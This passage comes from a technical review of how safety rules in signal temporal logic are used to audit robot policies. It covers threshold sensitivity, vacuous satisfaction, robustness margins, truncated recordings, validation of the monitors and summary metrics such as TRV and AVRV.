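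The joint torque limit of 87 N·m is correct for the first four joints of the simulated arm, but the rule also applies it to the wrist joints, which have a limit of 12 N·m. No rollout violated the rule, but this is therefore weak evidence that no wrist joint was overloaded. The tilt rule measures how far a held object has turned from its starting orientation, not from upright, so a robot that picked up a cup lying on its side and stood it upright would violate the rule.

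Fan and colleagues rescored the same recordings with different thresholds to see how much the choice mattered. The table shows the average share of successful rollouts that violated at least one rule.

| Thresholds | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| Original (200 N, 5 mm, 15°, 87 N·m) | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force limit 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force limit 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Displacement limit 10 mm | 17.4% | 45.8% |
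| Displacement limit 50 mm | 13.1% | 45.7% |
| Tilt limit 30° | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| Torque limit 176 N·m | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| All four relaxed (500 N, 50 mm, 30°, 176 N·m) | 2.4% | 19.0% |

Of the thresholds, the force limit has by far the largest effect on how many successes are judged unsafe. In the kitchens, raising it from 100 N to 500 N lowers the share of unsafe successes from nearly three quarters to about one quarter. A statement such as "46% of successes were unsafe" therefore means little without the thresholds used.

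A comparison between policies might still be reliable if a stricter limit affected them all similarly. Fan and colleagues tested this with Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They made six moderate changes to the thresholds and compared the new rankings with the originals for each combination of five task suites and three summary metrics, giving 90 comparisons. The average τ was 0.84, and the top policy stayed the same in 72 of the 90.

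These averages somewhat overstate the agreement, because in 33 comparisons the new threshold changed no policy's score and the rankings agreed automatically. In the other 57, the average τ was 0.75 and the top policy stayed the same in 39. Rankings by safety rate were most sensitive to the force limit. With a limit of 100 N, τ fell to 0.55, meaning roughly a fifth of all pairs of policies swapped places. With 500 N it was 0.68, and the safest policy changed in all five suites. Many of the policies have very similar safety rates, so a small shift can change which one ranks first. A buyer can trust a large gap between two policies under any sensible threshold, but shouldn't use these rankings to choose between policies with similar scores.

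### Rules that hold because nothing happened

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so the rule "if the robot is carrying the object, the tilt is below 15°" holds at every step for a robot that never picks anything up. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Because of it, an incompetent or idle robot can have a nearly perfect safety record.

Peng and colleagues tested VLAs without further training on the test tasks. These policies looked safe in 78% to 83% of rollouts, but in many rollouts they never touched a relevant object. When they did touch one, they violated a rule in 30% to 54% of cases. Training π0.5 on safe demonstrations raised the share of rollouts in which it touched a relevant object from 41% to 84%, and lowered the share of those rollouts that had a violation from 54% to 21%.

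The safety rate over all rollouts rose only from 78% to 82%, which understates this improvement. Peng and colleagues count only violations that occur after a policy first engages with an object, and the trained policy engaged in 84% of rollouts, compared with 41% for the untrained one. Among the rollouts with an engagement, the share with a violation fell from 54% to 21%. The untrained policy therefore violated a rule in about 0.41 × 0.54 = 22% of all rollouts, and the trained policy in about 0.84 × 0.21 = 18%.

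Fan and colleagues checked whether inaction had inflated their results. When they counted only rollouts in which the robot touched something, no policy's safety rate changed by more than 3.8 percentage points on any suite. That rules out complete idleness as an explanation, but a robot can touch many things without activating a particular rule. Their tilt rule, for instance, applies only while the robot is gripping the object and has lifted it more than 5 cm. A robot that carried a full cup 4 cm above the table could tip it over without violating that rule. An assessor can detect such gaps by recording how often each rule's condition arose, which is why Huang and colleagues divide violations by triggered events.

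### Rules that the task forces the robot to break

Sometimes the robot cannot do its job without violating a rule. To put a bottle into a wine rack, it has to tilt the bottle by about 60°, so every success would break a 15° tilt limit. Opening a drawer moves the drawer, which a rule against moving other objects would count as a violation.

Fan and colleagues handle such cases by using an applicability registry to determine which rules apply to each task. Each task has tags for the signals the simulator provides, what the robot has to do, and relevant properties of the objects, such as whether they can spill. A rule applies if the task has all of the tags the rule requires and none of the tags that invalidate it. The rule against moving bystander objects, for example, requires a simulator that tracks those objects, and does not apply if the goal is to move a door, drawer or knob. Between three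 and seven of the eight rules apply to each task.

All 58 tasks use this shared system without exception, so an assessor can't switch off a rule where a favoured policy does badly. The tags are fairly coarse, though, because a tag that invalidates a rule does so for the whole rollout, even if the conflict concerns only part of the task. In the stove task, the robot has to turn a knob, so the registry drops the rule on bystander objects. The robot could then knock over everything on the worktop while carrying the moka pot without violating that rule. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of combined tasks can miss violations in this way. With temporal logic, the assessor can instead restrict the rule to one phase, as in G (carrying → displacement < 5 mm).

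The registry does not catch every conflict. For each task, Fan and colleagues looked at the policy with the lowest share of unsafe runs among its successes. If even this policy often succeeds unsafely, the task itself may be the cause. They examined 58 tasks on which at least three policies succeeded. On 15 of them, the best policy still violated a rule in at least 20% of its successes, and on four in more than half:

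| Task | Violations among successes, best policy |
|---|---|
| Move an object from a drawer to the counter | 100% |
| A knob-turning task in LIBERO | 89.5% |
| Move an object from the counter to a cabinet | 76.7% |
| Turn on a microwave | 57.1% |

On the drawer task, every successful rollout of every policy violated a rule. It may be impossible to take an object out of that drawer within the limits, in which case the rule or the task needs to change. Or the policies may all have learned the same rough technique. Fan and colleagues say they cannot tell from their figures which explanation is correct.

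A single safe success, whether by a policy, a motion planner or a person controlling the arm remotely, would show that a task can be completed without breaking the rule. Peng and colleagues have this evidence for their own benchmark. They collected 40 demonstrations for each of their 200 basic tasks and kept only those that completed the task without a violation, so every one of these tasks has a safe solution and a policy's violations can't be blamed on the task. Before exempting a task from a rule because all policies break it, an assessor should look for such a demonstration, since the exemption would otherwise excuse a fault that the policies share.

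### Whether people can tell what a formula permits

Researchers often recommend temporal logic, saying that people can read it. If so, a regulator could check a set of formulas for gaps. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this claim with 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves familiar with formal methods.

The participants judged rules for a simulated game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed a starting position and an STL specification for the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to avoid the stationary red players and bring the flag home. Participants had to say whether the specification was valid (every plan that satisfied it would win), whether it permitted a plan with which blue would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. Everyone learned the notation, practised with feedback, and then judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. They earned 67 cents for each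 correct answer, with a bonus for the highest score.

An assessor who approves a set of safety rules has to make the same kind of judgement.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right about specifications that permitted a losing plan, where errors are more dangerous. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their correct ones.

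People with more experience of formal methods did better, but the correlation was modest (0.28). Siu and colleagues also presented some specifications as indented English text or decision trees, but neither format made a significant difference. The length and nesting of the formulas made no significant difference either, although none had more than 49 symbols.

The result leaves open whether experts can review safety rules. Only a few participants had relevant experience, and participants worked alone and couldn't run the formula on an example. Judging all possible plans is also harder than understanding one rule about speed. Still, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on a quick read-through, and there is little evidence in favour of it. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on people other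 than their own authors. They also summarise earlier studies by Greenman and colleagues, in which trained users frequently misunderstood "eventually" and "until". These users often made mistakes when translating English into logic but tended to do well when translating logic into English.

### Translation by language models

Writing formulas is harder than reading them, so a language model could write them and people could review the result. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model in this way. The model receives an instruction, the current camera view and a record of earlier attempts, and produces one STL formula for the whole task. The formula contains constraints that must hold throughout, such as avoiding an obstacle, and a sequence of goals with time windows. The model has to choose its predicates from a fixed library, so a program can always evaluate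 the formula, but a hazard with no suitable predicate is difficult or impossible to express.

A conventional motion planner and controller then carry out the formula. On 49 combinations of a task and an added constraint, the system completed the task safely in 80% of cases and violated constraints in 20%. SmolVLA completed the task safely in 14% of cases and violated constraints in 66%. These figures measure the whole robot system, not the share of instructions the model translated correctly. A failure may come from the planner or the grasp, and a run may succeed despite a faulty formula.

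In an audit, a faulty translation could easily go unnoticed. Suppose the instruction is to carry a cup to the table without passing over the laptop, and the model omits the laptop condition. The formula is grammatical, every signal in it exists, and the robot satisfies it by carrying the cup over the laptop. In the system of Torshizi and colleagues, the controller and the monitor use the same formula, so the monitor would report success. Someone has to compare the formula with the original intention, and that person faces the difficulty that Siu and colleagues measured.

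People may find it easier to judge examples than formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which the user never sees a formula. A program starts with up to millions of candidate LTLf formulas and shows the user traces. The user labels each trace as acceptable or not and, where possible, answers questions in ordinary language. Each label eliminates the candidates that conflict with it. In the paper's example, a mobile robot fetches and delivers objects. The method starts from two labelled traces, and a simulated teacher answers in place of a real user. Real users will sometimes mislabel a trace or change their minds, and one wrong label can eliminate the correct formula.

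## The verdict on one trace and its margin

The third premise is that the checking program returns "satisfied" exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. For most traces, checking the formula is simple arithmetic, but it becomes difficult when the recording stops too early, when something happens between two entries, or when a signal is so close to a threshold that a tiny change would reverse the verdict.

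### From a formula to a number

With a minimum distance of 0.5 m, a robot that passes an obstacle at 0.51 m gets the same yes-or-no verdict as one that passes at 3 m. Fainekos and Pappas (*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, 2009) and Donzé and Maler (*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, 2010) therefore calculate a robustness value, whose sign gives the verdict and whose size gives the margin. The calculation starts with the predicates and works outwards through the formula.

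| Formula | Robustness value at step t |
|---|---|
| μ(s) ≥ c | μ(s) − c |
| ¬φ | The value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | The smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | The larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | The smallest value of φ from step t+a to step t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | The largest value of φ from step t+a to step t+b |
| φ U ψ | For each step t′ from t onwards, take the smaller of ψ's value at t′ and the lowest value of φ before t′. The result is the largest of these numbers. |

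"And" takes the minimum because a conjunction fails if its weakest part fails, and "or" takes the maximum because one satisfied part is enough. "Always" applies "and" across the steps, and "eventually" applies "or". An implication φ → ψ means "not φ, or ψ", so its value is the larger of ψ's value and the negative of φ's value. Donzé and Maler count a value of exactly zero as satisfied by convention.

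Definitions of "until" differ on the steps at which φ must hold. In the table, φ doesn't have to hold at the step where ψ becomes true. Donzé and Maler's yes-or-no definition requires it there, but their definition of the robustness value does not. Fainekos and Pappas exempt both that step and the current step, at which the formula is evaluated. On a sampled trace, a grasp naturally loosens at the step in which the gripper opens, so the strictest reading of "stable until released" would make nearly every ordinary release a violation. Two programs without any bugs could therefore return opposite verdicts on the same file. Testing them on a few short hand-made traces with known answers before the audit starts will usually expose such a difference.

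### A worked trace

Suppose a wheeled robot logs its distance to the nearest obstacle at six steps, and the rule is "whenever closer than 0.5 m, be at 0.5 m or more within 2 steps":

G (d < 0.5 → F[0,2] d ≥ 0.5)

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (m) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| d − 0.5 | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Implication, 2 steps allowed | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
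| Implication, 1 step allowed | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

At step 2 the robot is too close, and the rule gives it until step 4 to restore the distance. The values of d − 0.5 at steps 2, 3 and 4 are −0.10, −0.05 and +0.05, and "eventually" takes the largest, +0.05. The implication takes the larger of +0.05 and the current step's −0.10, so its value at step 2 is also +0.05. "Always" then takes the smallest value in the row, which is +0.05, so the trace complies with a robustness value of +0.05 m.

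If the rule allowed only 1 step, the window at step 2 would contain −0.10 and −0.05. The larger value, −0.05, is also the smallest number in its row, so the trace would violate the rule by 0.05 m. A single distance determines each result, 0.55 m with two steps allowed and 0.45 m with one.

### What the margin guarantees

Donzé and Maler restate a theorem of Fainekos and Pappas: if a trace has robustness r, any trace whose compared quantities differ from it by less than the size of r at every moment gets the same verdict. In the example, every distance could be off by any amount under 5 cm and the robot would still have complied. If the lidar is accurate to 3 cm, sensor error can't have caused the verdict. The theorem holds for any STL formula, whereas the earlier test of adding and subtracting the sensor error worked only for rules where a larger distance never hurts.

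Fainekos and Pappas define the robustness degree of a trace as its exact distance from the nearest trace with the opposite verdict. They prove that the recursive calculation never overstates this distance, but it can understate it. For example, the formula "d is at least 0.5 m or d is below 0.5 m" is true of every trace, so no change could make it false, but at a distance of 0.6 m the recursion gives a margin of only 0.1 m.

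The guarantee covers changes to the recorded signal, not changes to the world. If the obstacle had been 3 cm away from its original position, the controller would have received different readings and might have taken a different route. Fainekos and Pappas can draw conclusions about other runs only when the margin exceeds a known bound on how far apart runs from similar starting conditions can get. Such a bound is rarely available for a large neural network acting on camera images. A large margin therefore makes the verdict on this run more reliable, but it is much weaker evidence about the next run.

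### When the recording stops too early

Suppose the wheeled robot's log had ended after its fourth sample, 0.45 m at step 3. The robot had been too close since step 2 and had until step 4 to get clear. Whether it complied depends on the next reading, which is missing from the recording. It complied if that reading was 0.55 m, for example, but not if it was still 0.45 m.

The assessor already knows that the final value for these four steps will lie between −0.05 and +0.10 m, whatever happens next. The window that starts at step 1 is complete and has a value of +0.10 m, so the final value can't be higher than that. The windows that start at steps 2 and 3 already contain the reading of 0.45 m, so neither can end up below −0.05 m. Since the range includes both signs, the assessor should report "unknown", the third verdict that Bollig gives to live monitors.

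Many definitions still give a verdict when the recording ends before the window does. Fainekos and Pappas cut each window off at the end of the recording. At step 2 this leaves only 0.40 and 0.45 m, so the value is −0.05 m and the trace counts as a violation. When the whole window lies beyond the end, "eventually" gets a value of minus infinity and "always" gets plus infinity. A trace can therefore fail because the recording ended before a required event happened, or pass because it ended before a forbidden one did. For example, a robot that had to stand still for two seconds would pass if it stood still for a tenth of a second and the recording then stopped.

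Huang and colleagues deal with the problem in the formulas themselves. They use weak until where a robot may legitimately finish in the middle of an obligation, for example while still holding an object. Where something has to happen, they replace the open-ended "eventually" with a limit of 100 steps, or 5 seconds. An open-ended rule could fail only at the last step of the recording, leaving no time to observe whether the robot recovered. The limit works best if the recording continues for those five seconds. If it stops two seconds after a release, with the object still rolling, the formula is false even though the deadline has not passed.

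Mensah and Kress-Gazit use operators that look backwards, so no window extends past the end of the trace. The same difficulty arises at the beginning instead, where a window can reach back before the first entry.

The simplest remedy is to keep recording after the task is finished, at least until the longest deadline in the rules has passed. Simulated evaluations often stop when the task is finished. Mensah and Kress-Gazit's example LIBERO loop, for instance, stops as soon as the benchmark reports success.

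### Events between two samples

A violation can also begin and end between two entries. The robustness value can help rule this out. Suppose a robot logs 20 entries per second and its distance to the nearest obstacle never changes faster than 1 m/s. Every moment is within 0.025 seconds of some entry, so the distance never differs from the nearest logged one by more than 2.5 cm. If the rule is "always at least 0.5 m" and the smallest logged distance is 0.53 m, the robustness value is 3 cm, so the robot complied between the entries too. If the smallest logged distance is 0.51 m, the value is only 1 cm, and the robot may have broken the rule between entries.

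Fainekos and Pappas turn this idea into general conditions for judging a continuous signal from its samples. The signal must not change by more than the robustness value between any two samples, and the samples must be close enough together for the deadlines in the formula. *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* (2007) had already proposed the approach for MITL, a close relative of STL.

The density condition matters because sampling leaves uncertainty about timing as well as distance. In the worked trace, the robot was too close at steps 2 and 3 and clear at steps 1 and 4. It may have been too close for almost three intervals, from just after step 1 to just before step 4, or for barely more than one. If the intended rule was that the robot must be clear again within the time of two intervals, the trace doesn't show whether it met the rule. To be sure that a trace that passes meets the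 rule, an assessor can shorten the deadline by one interval. That allows only one step, and this trace fails.

The method needs a limit on how fast the signal can change, and contact force has no useful limit. The force of a knock can rise from zero to several hundred newtons and fall back within a few milliseconds. Twenty readings of 50 N therefore do not show that the force stayed below 200 N, even though the margin is 150 N at every reading. Checking a force limit on a real robot requires a sensor that samples much faster or holds the peak value between readings.

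### Margins in time, and averages

Taking extremes discards a lot of information. Donzé and Maler illustrate this with the rule that a signal must become positive at some point within a window. One signal is positive for most of the window, another has a single short spike, and a third becomes positive just before the deadline. All three get the same robustness value if they reach the same peak, but a slight delay would make the third fail.

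Time robustness measures how far events could shift earlier or later without changing the verdict. In the worked trace, the robot has 5 cm to spare in distance but recovers at step 4, the last step allowed, so a delay of one step would have been a violation.

Requiring a larger margin in space can leave a smaller margin in time, and Donzé and Maler also define a combined measure that gives the time margin for each chosen space margin. With a limit of 0.45 m instead of 0.5 m, the robot would have recovered by step 3, with one step to spare. With a limit of 0.6 m, it would have recovered only at step 5, one step late. A list of these paired margins describes the run better than a single number, but it is harder to put in a table of results.

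Another possibility is to average over the steps, so that a long violation counts for more than a momentary one. A plain average can give the wrong verdict, though. For the rule "always at least 0.5 m", the six values of d − 0.5 in the worked trace average +0.10 m, although the robot broke the rule at two steps. Averaging only the violating steps, if there are any, corrects the sign and gives −0.075 m here. However, the theorem about tolerated changes no longer holds, because an average can be large while one step is close to the limit. The ordinary robustness value is better for deciding whether a verdict can be trusted, and an average is better for describing how a run went.

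### The automaton and why it resets

LTLf predicates are only true or false, so a program that checks LTLf formulas returns a verdict without a margin. Huang and colleagues compile each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which has a starting state, a list of accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and each combination of true predicates. A finite trace satisfies the formula if and only if the automaton is in an accepting state after the last step. The current state contains everything relevant about the past, so the program does not need to store earlier steps.

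The automaton for the grasp rule can't leave its rejecting state, so it reports only the first violation in a trace. This is enough for a simple verdict, but it leaves out later violations. If an object slips in the gripper at step 30, sits firmly again from step 36, and slips again at step 80, the automaton reports the slip at step 30 but not the one at step 80.

Huang and colleagues therefore pair every formula with a recovery formula. For the grasp rule, the recovery condition is that the gripper holds the object firmly again or no longer holds it. When the automaton enters the rejecting state, the program records a violation. Once the recovery condition is met, the program returns the automaton to its starting state. In the example, it would record two violations, the first lasting six steps. The trace still violates the rule, but the assessor can now distinguish a single slip from fumbling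 throughout.

The program runs 20 formulas built from 52 predicates. They are more complicated than the ten published templates because several templates would give wrong verdicts if taken literally. For example, an object that slips out of a closing gripper and lands on the table could count as "released" and satisfy the grasp template. A second formula checks that every grasp ends in a deliberate release, meaning that the gripper is opening or the object already has support. It makes an exception when the contact signal drops out briefly but the gripper and the object never separate.

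Some of the changes affect what counts as a hazard. The template for collisions forbids any unsafe contact, but the formula in use reports a violation only after unsafe contact has lasted for more than 20 consecutive steps, or one second. It has no force threshold, so a hard knock that lasts half a second is not a violation. In the stability signals that Huang and colleagues measured, noise lasted 1 or 2 steps and genuine stability at least 7, so a 5-step filter separates the two. Contact durations had no such gap, so they set the tolerance at the 90th percentile of the durations they measured. The monitor's verdict of "no violation" is correct for the formula it runs, but a reader who knew only the template would think it meant that no unsafe contact had occurred.

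### Near misses in the test for success

A benchmark's test for success is also a rule with thresholds, although benchmarks rarely write it in STL. The test affects safety results because a run counts as an unsafe success only if it passes. Mensah and Kress-Gazit rewrote the success criteria of several simulated tasks as STL formulas and calculated robustness values for them.

In one LIBERO task, the robot has to put a packet of chocolate pudding in a basket. Two VLAs attempted it 50 times each. VLA-Adapter succeeded 46 times and OpenVLA 26 times. VLA-Adapter's narrowest success passed by 0.056 mm, and OpenVLA's nearest failure missed by 14.9 mm. In both runs the packet ended up just inside the basket, away from the middle, and a person would probably describe both results the same way. Other runs were clear-cut. VLA-Adapter's best placement had a margin of 57.9 mm, and one OpenVLA run had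 a margin of −448.5 mm because the robot put a juice carton in the basket instead of the pudding.

In another task, the robot has to place two mugs on two plates. Each mug must touch its plate, with its centre less than 30 mm horizontally from the plate's centre. VLA-Adapter succeeded in all 50 runs and π0.5 in 45. All five failures were within 4 mm of the threshold, with both mugs standing on their plates. Mensah and Kress-Gazit argue that these runs carried out the instruction. If they count as successes, both policies score 50 out of 50.

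However, this correction can only turn failures into successes, so an assessor who reconsiders failures that missed by 4 mm should also inspect successes that passed by 4 mm. The margins are most useful for choosing which recordings to watch, because nobody can watch hundreds of them.

A combined value can also hide the reason for a failure. In a bowl-stacking task from RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, all six failures of π0.5 received the same partial score. Mensah and Kress-Gazit calculated a separate value for each requirement. In one run, the robot stacked the bowls correctly but did not return its arms to their starting positions. In another, it returned its arms but the bowls had tipped over. The minimum over all requirements would not distinguish these cases, although only the second left an unstable object behind.

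The mug task also shows what a recording can miss when it stops at the moment of success. OpenVLA-OFT had completed the task 47 times. Mensah and Kress-Gazit repeated those runs, with identical simulator states up to the first success, and let the policy act for one more second. The goal stayed satisfied for that whole second in only 16 of the 47 runs. In one of the others, a mug touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it back up by 26.5 mm.

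The other 31 runs are not necessarily failures. A run missed the condition if the goal lapsed at even one of 20 steps, and some of these lapses may have been brief. But a robot in a kitchen keeps operating after it satisfies a benchmark, and the original recordings contain almost no data for checking a safety rule about what happens after a release, such as whether the object settles.

### The cost of checking

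Mensah and Kress-Gazit measured how much monitoring slowed the control loop on 36 LIBERO tasks, running each one without monitoring, with signal extraction only, and with full checking. The robot's actions and the simulator's states were identical in all three runs, so the monitor did not influence the behaviour it recorded. Full checking made the loop 17.6% slower on average, with a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points across tasks.

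| Part of one control step | Average time |
|---|---|
| The policy calculates its action | 15.7 ms |
| The simulator advances | 7.2 ms |
| The monitor extracts the signals | 3.3 ms |
| The monitor evaluates the formulas | 0.49 ms |
| The monitor stores its results | 0.04 ms |

Reading the simulator's state takes up about 86% of the monitor's time, and evaluating the formulas takes very little. A recording of 500 steps takes about a quarter of a second to check, which is fast enough to run a second, independently written checker on the same files to catch programming errors.

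### Comparing verdicts with human judgement

Even an exact automaton gives bad verdicts if its predicates are wrong, for instance if "stable grasp" is true of a loose grasp. Huang and colleagues tested their monitor on recordings of people completing the tasks by controlling the simulated robots remotely. Careful operators should break few rules, so if the monitor constantly reported violations, most would probably be false alarms.

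| | Human demonstrations | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa365: rule checks that found a violation | 0.73% | 6.6% |
| LIBERO: rule checks that found a violation | 0.10% | 0.8% |

The monitor reported violations eight to nine times as often for the policies as for the human operators. It also reported some for the operators, which is plausible because people sometimes bump into cupboards or put things down hard.

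A person then reviewed all 81 violations in the demonstrations and 19 cases that the monitor had classified as compliant. The reviewer watched the video next to a reconstruction of the simulator's state and agreed with the monitor in all 100 cases.

This is good evidence that the monitor rarely raises false alarms on human demonstrations. It is weaker evidence about the policies, whose rollouts the reviewer did not check. Failing policies retry, regrasp and knock into things, and a contact signal or grasp predicate is more likely to be wrong when they do. The reviewer could also see the monitor's verdict and the timeline of each predicate while deciding, which makes agreement more likely than in a blind review.

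The audit gives little information about missed violations, which matter more for safety. It found no errors in the 19 "satisfied" verdicts it checked, but even if those were a random sample, the true share of wrong "satisfied" verdicts could be as high as about 15% at 95% confidence.

The one-second (20-step) tolerance for contact shows the difficulty. Huang and colleagues varied seven thresholds and compared the new verdicts with the reviewer's 100 labels. Six made no difference. For the contact tolerance, agreement stayed at 100% up to the chosen 20 steps and fell to 75% at 40. They take this as support for 20 steps, and it does show that a much longer tolerance would miss violations that a person recognises. But the 81 violations came from a monitor that already ignored contacts of up to one second. A short, hard collision could appear in the audit only among the 19 "satisfied" cases,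 so the test can hardly show that 20 steps is too lenient. In a better audit, a reviewer would mark every hazard in a random sample of policy rollouts without seeing the monitor's verdicts, and the audit would then count how many of those hazards the monitor had found.

### Why a margin is not a measure of harm

Researchers often read the robustness value as a measure of severity. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) describe it as how much a trajectory would have to change to reverse the verdict, so a small racing car that comes within 1 m of a wall has a value of 1. They also describe it as how severely the trajectory violates the specification. Sakano and colleagues treat large negative values as severe violations, but they warn that values for different formulas are not on a common scale and compare them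 only within one rule.

Only the reading in terms of alteration follows from the definition. How bad a violation is depends on facts that the formula may not contain. Under the distance rule, a robot that touches an obstacle has a distance of zero, so d − 0.5 takes its lowest possible value, −0.5 m. A 10 kg robot that nudges a wall at 0.1 m/s, with a kinetic energy of 0.05 joules, gets the same value as one that hits a child at 2 m/s, with 20 joules. A robot that stops 1 cm from the child hurts nobody but gets almost the same value, −0.49 m.

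The value can also fail to show how long a force lasted. Under Mensah and Kress-Gazit's rule for the stove, a steady press of 150 N and a single spike of 290 N both have a value of −10 N.

The margin also depends on how the assessor writes the predicate. The conditions d ≥ 0.5 and d² ≥ 0.25 permit the same distances, but at 0.3 m the first gives −0.20 and the second gives −0.16. If the log were in centimetres, the first would give −20. If a formula combines a distance with a speed, the minimum compares metres with metres per second, so the choice of units can decide which part determines the value.

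Sakano and colleagues restrict the comparison to one rule at a time, which removes the problem of units. Within one rule, a larger violation is often worse than a smaller one. At the same speed and near the same kind of obstacle, passing at 10 cm is usually more dangerous than passing at 40 cm. The comparison fails when speed, duration or the thing at risk differs between runs, as it usually does in a varied test. To get a margin that tracks harm, an assessor has to put the harm into the predicate, for example by limiting impact energy instead of distance. That requires logging speed and mass as well as position, and someone still has to decide how much energy a person, a wall or a wine glass can withstand.

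## Adding up margins across rollouts, and retraining on the result

A robustness value describes one trace under one rule, so an audit with 100 rollouts and three rules produces 300 values. The fourth premise is that assessors can reduce these values to a few figures without losing anything that would change the judgement. *ROVER*, in which Sakano and colleagues put a regulator in charge of the check, allows a direct test of this premise because it defines its summary figures exactly and reports them before and after retraining.

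### A regulator, a designer and six rules

After checking the rollouts, the regulator sends recommendations to the designer, who decides whether to keep, retrain or replace the controller. The designer trains the controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. The designer therefore acts on a recommendation by changing the reward.

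Sakano and colleagues ran this cycle once for each of two controllers. One drives a kart around the Mario Circuit 1 track in the Super Nintendo version of *Mario Kart*. The other steers a simulated TurtleBot3 through a 5 × 5 m arena with obstacles. They recorded 100 rollouts of each controller before retraining and 100 afterwards. Every kart run used the same track and conditions, so the runs differed only because the controller chooses its actions partly at random. The robot had to reach a randomly placed goal in each run.

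| Controller | Rule | Satisfied before | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kart | Never exceed a speed of 900 | 30% | 83% |
| Kart | After leaving the track, return to it in time | 8% | 99% |
| Kart | After a turn begins, wait until it has levelled out before accelerating | 87% | 95% |
| Robot | After a sharp turn begins, turn gently again within 50 steps and keep that up for 5 | 9% | 36% |
| Robot | Reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
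| Robot | After coming within 0.5 m of an obstacle, move away within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

The kart's original reward favoured passing checkpoints, continuing to move, staying on the road and finishing the lap quickly. The regulators preferred safety to lap time, so the designers increased the reward for staying on the road, reduced the reward for a fast lap and added a term for speed. For the robot, they increased the penalty for being close to obstacles and added a small penalty for abrupt changes in turning.

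Satisfaction rose for all six rules, but the new rewards may not account for all of the improvement. The robot's original controller had trained for only 500 episodes, and *SAFE-SMART*, the first version of the study, describes it as poorly trained and unsafe. The designers then trained it for a few hundred more. A poorly trained controller would probably improve with extra training under the old rewards too. To separate the two effects, they would have needed a third controller with the same extra training and unchanged rewards.

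The robot's rules are also less about safety than the word "compliance" suggests. The rule on sharp turns is meant to reduce wheel wear, and the time limit concerns performance. Only the rule on lingering protects anything around the robot, and none of the three forbids collisions outright. The retrained robot still lingered in a third of its rollouts. At most 36% of rollouts satisfied all three rules, but the exact share can't be calculated from the three separate percentages.

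### Good runs can cancel bad ones

Sakano and colleagues summarise the N robustness values for each rule in three ways:

| Figure | Calculation | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total Robustness Value (TRV) | ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_N | Typical performance |
| Largest Robustness Value (LRV) | The lowest of ρ₁, …, ρ_N | The worst violation |
| Average Violation Robustness Value (AVRV) | The sum of the negative values, divided by how many there are | Average depth of a violation |

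The name "largest" is confusing, since LRV is the lowest value and refers to the largest violation.

Before retraining, the kart broke the speed limit in 70 of 100 rollouts. Its AVRV was −11.45, so it typically exceeded the limit by 11 to 12 units. Its TRV was −0.13, so a regulator who looked only at the TRV would think the kart was almost exactly on the limit.

The 70 violations add up to about −801. The overall figure is near zero, so the 30 compliant rollouts must have contributed about +800, or roughly +26 each. Their surplus cancelled the violations in the total, but driving slowly in one rollout does nothing for someone the kart hits at high speed in another.

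Compliant rollouts are not necessarily good ones. A kart that gets stuck before picking up speed stays far below the limit, so it has a large margin. If a controller gets stuck more often, its TRV for this rule rises.

The size of the violations is also hard to interpret. TASVideos, a website that documents video game mechanics, lists normal top speeds from 863 to 943 in the game's internal units, depending on the driver, plus 8 for each coin the driver holds. The limit of 900 is probably in the same units. If so, the kart reached 912 in its worst violation and about 911 in an average one. One group of drivers has a top speed of exactly 911. If the kart had one of these drivers, nearly every violation means only that it reached full speed, and the driver's top speed determined how large the violation could be.

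TRV also has a problem of definition. The formula makes it a sum, but the result tables in *SAFE-SMART* label it "average performance". The robot's figures settle which it is there. For sharp turns, the TRV is −1.43 and the lowest single value is −0.03. An average can't be below the lowest value, so −1.43 must be a total, and the average over 100 rollouts is about −0.014. A total depends on how many rollouts the assessor ran. With 200 rollouts of the same robot, it would be about −2.9, and the robot would seem to have become twice as bad. (For the kart's speed rule, the compliant rollouts average about +26 if −0.13 is an average and about +27 if it is a total.)

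### Why the average violation can get worse as the controller improves

AVRV ignores compliant rollouts, so they can't offset violations, but it doesn't account for the number of violations. Under the rule on waiting to accelerate, the kart's violating rollouts fell from 13 to 5 after retraining, yet its AVRV went from −1.56 to −2.13, which looks like a deterioration.

| Waiting to accelerate | Before | After |
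|---|---|---|
| Violating rollouts out of 100 | 13 | 5 |
| Average violation (AVRV) | −1.56 | −2.13 |
| Sum of all violations | −20.3 | −10.7 |
| Sum divided by all 100 rollouts | −0.20 | −0.11 |

The sum of the violations roughly halved. The figures are what you would expect if retraining had removed eight fairly mild violations, averaging −1.2, and left the deeper ones. The average got worse because the mild violations no longer diluted it. Chance may also have played a part, since there were so few violations. Even the fall from 13 to 5 is not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p ≈ 0.08, Fisher's exact test).

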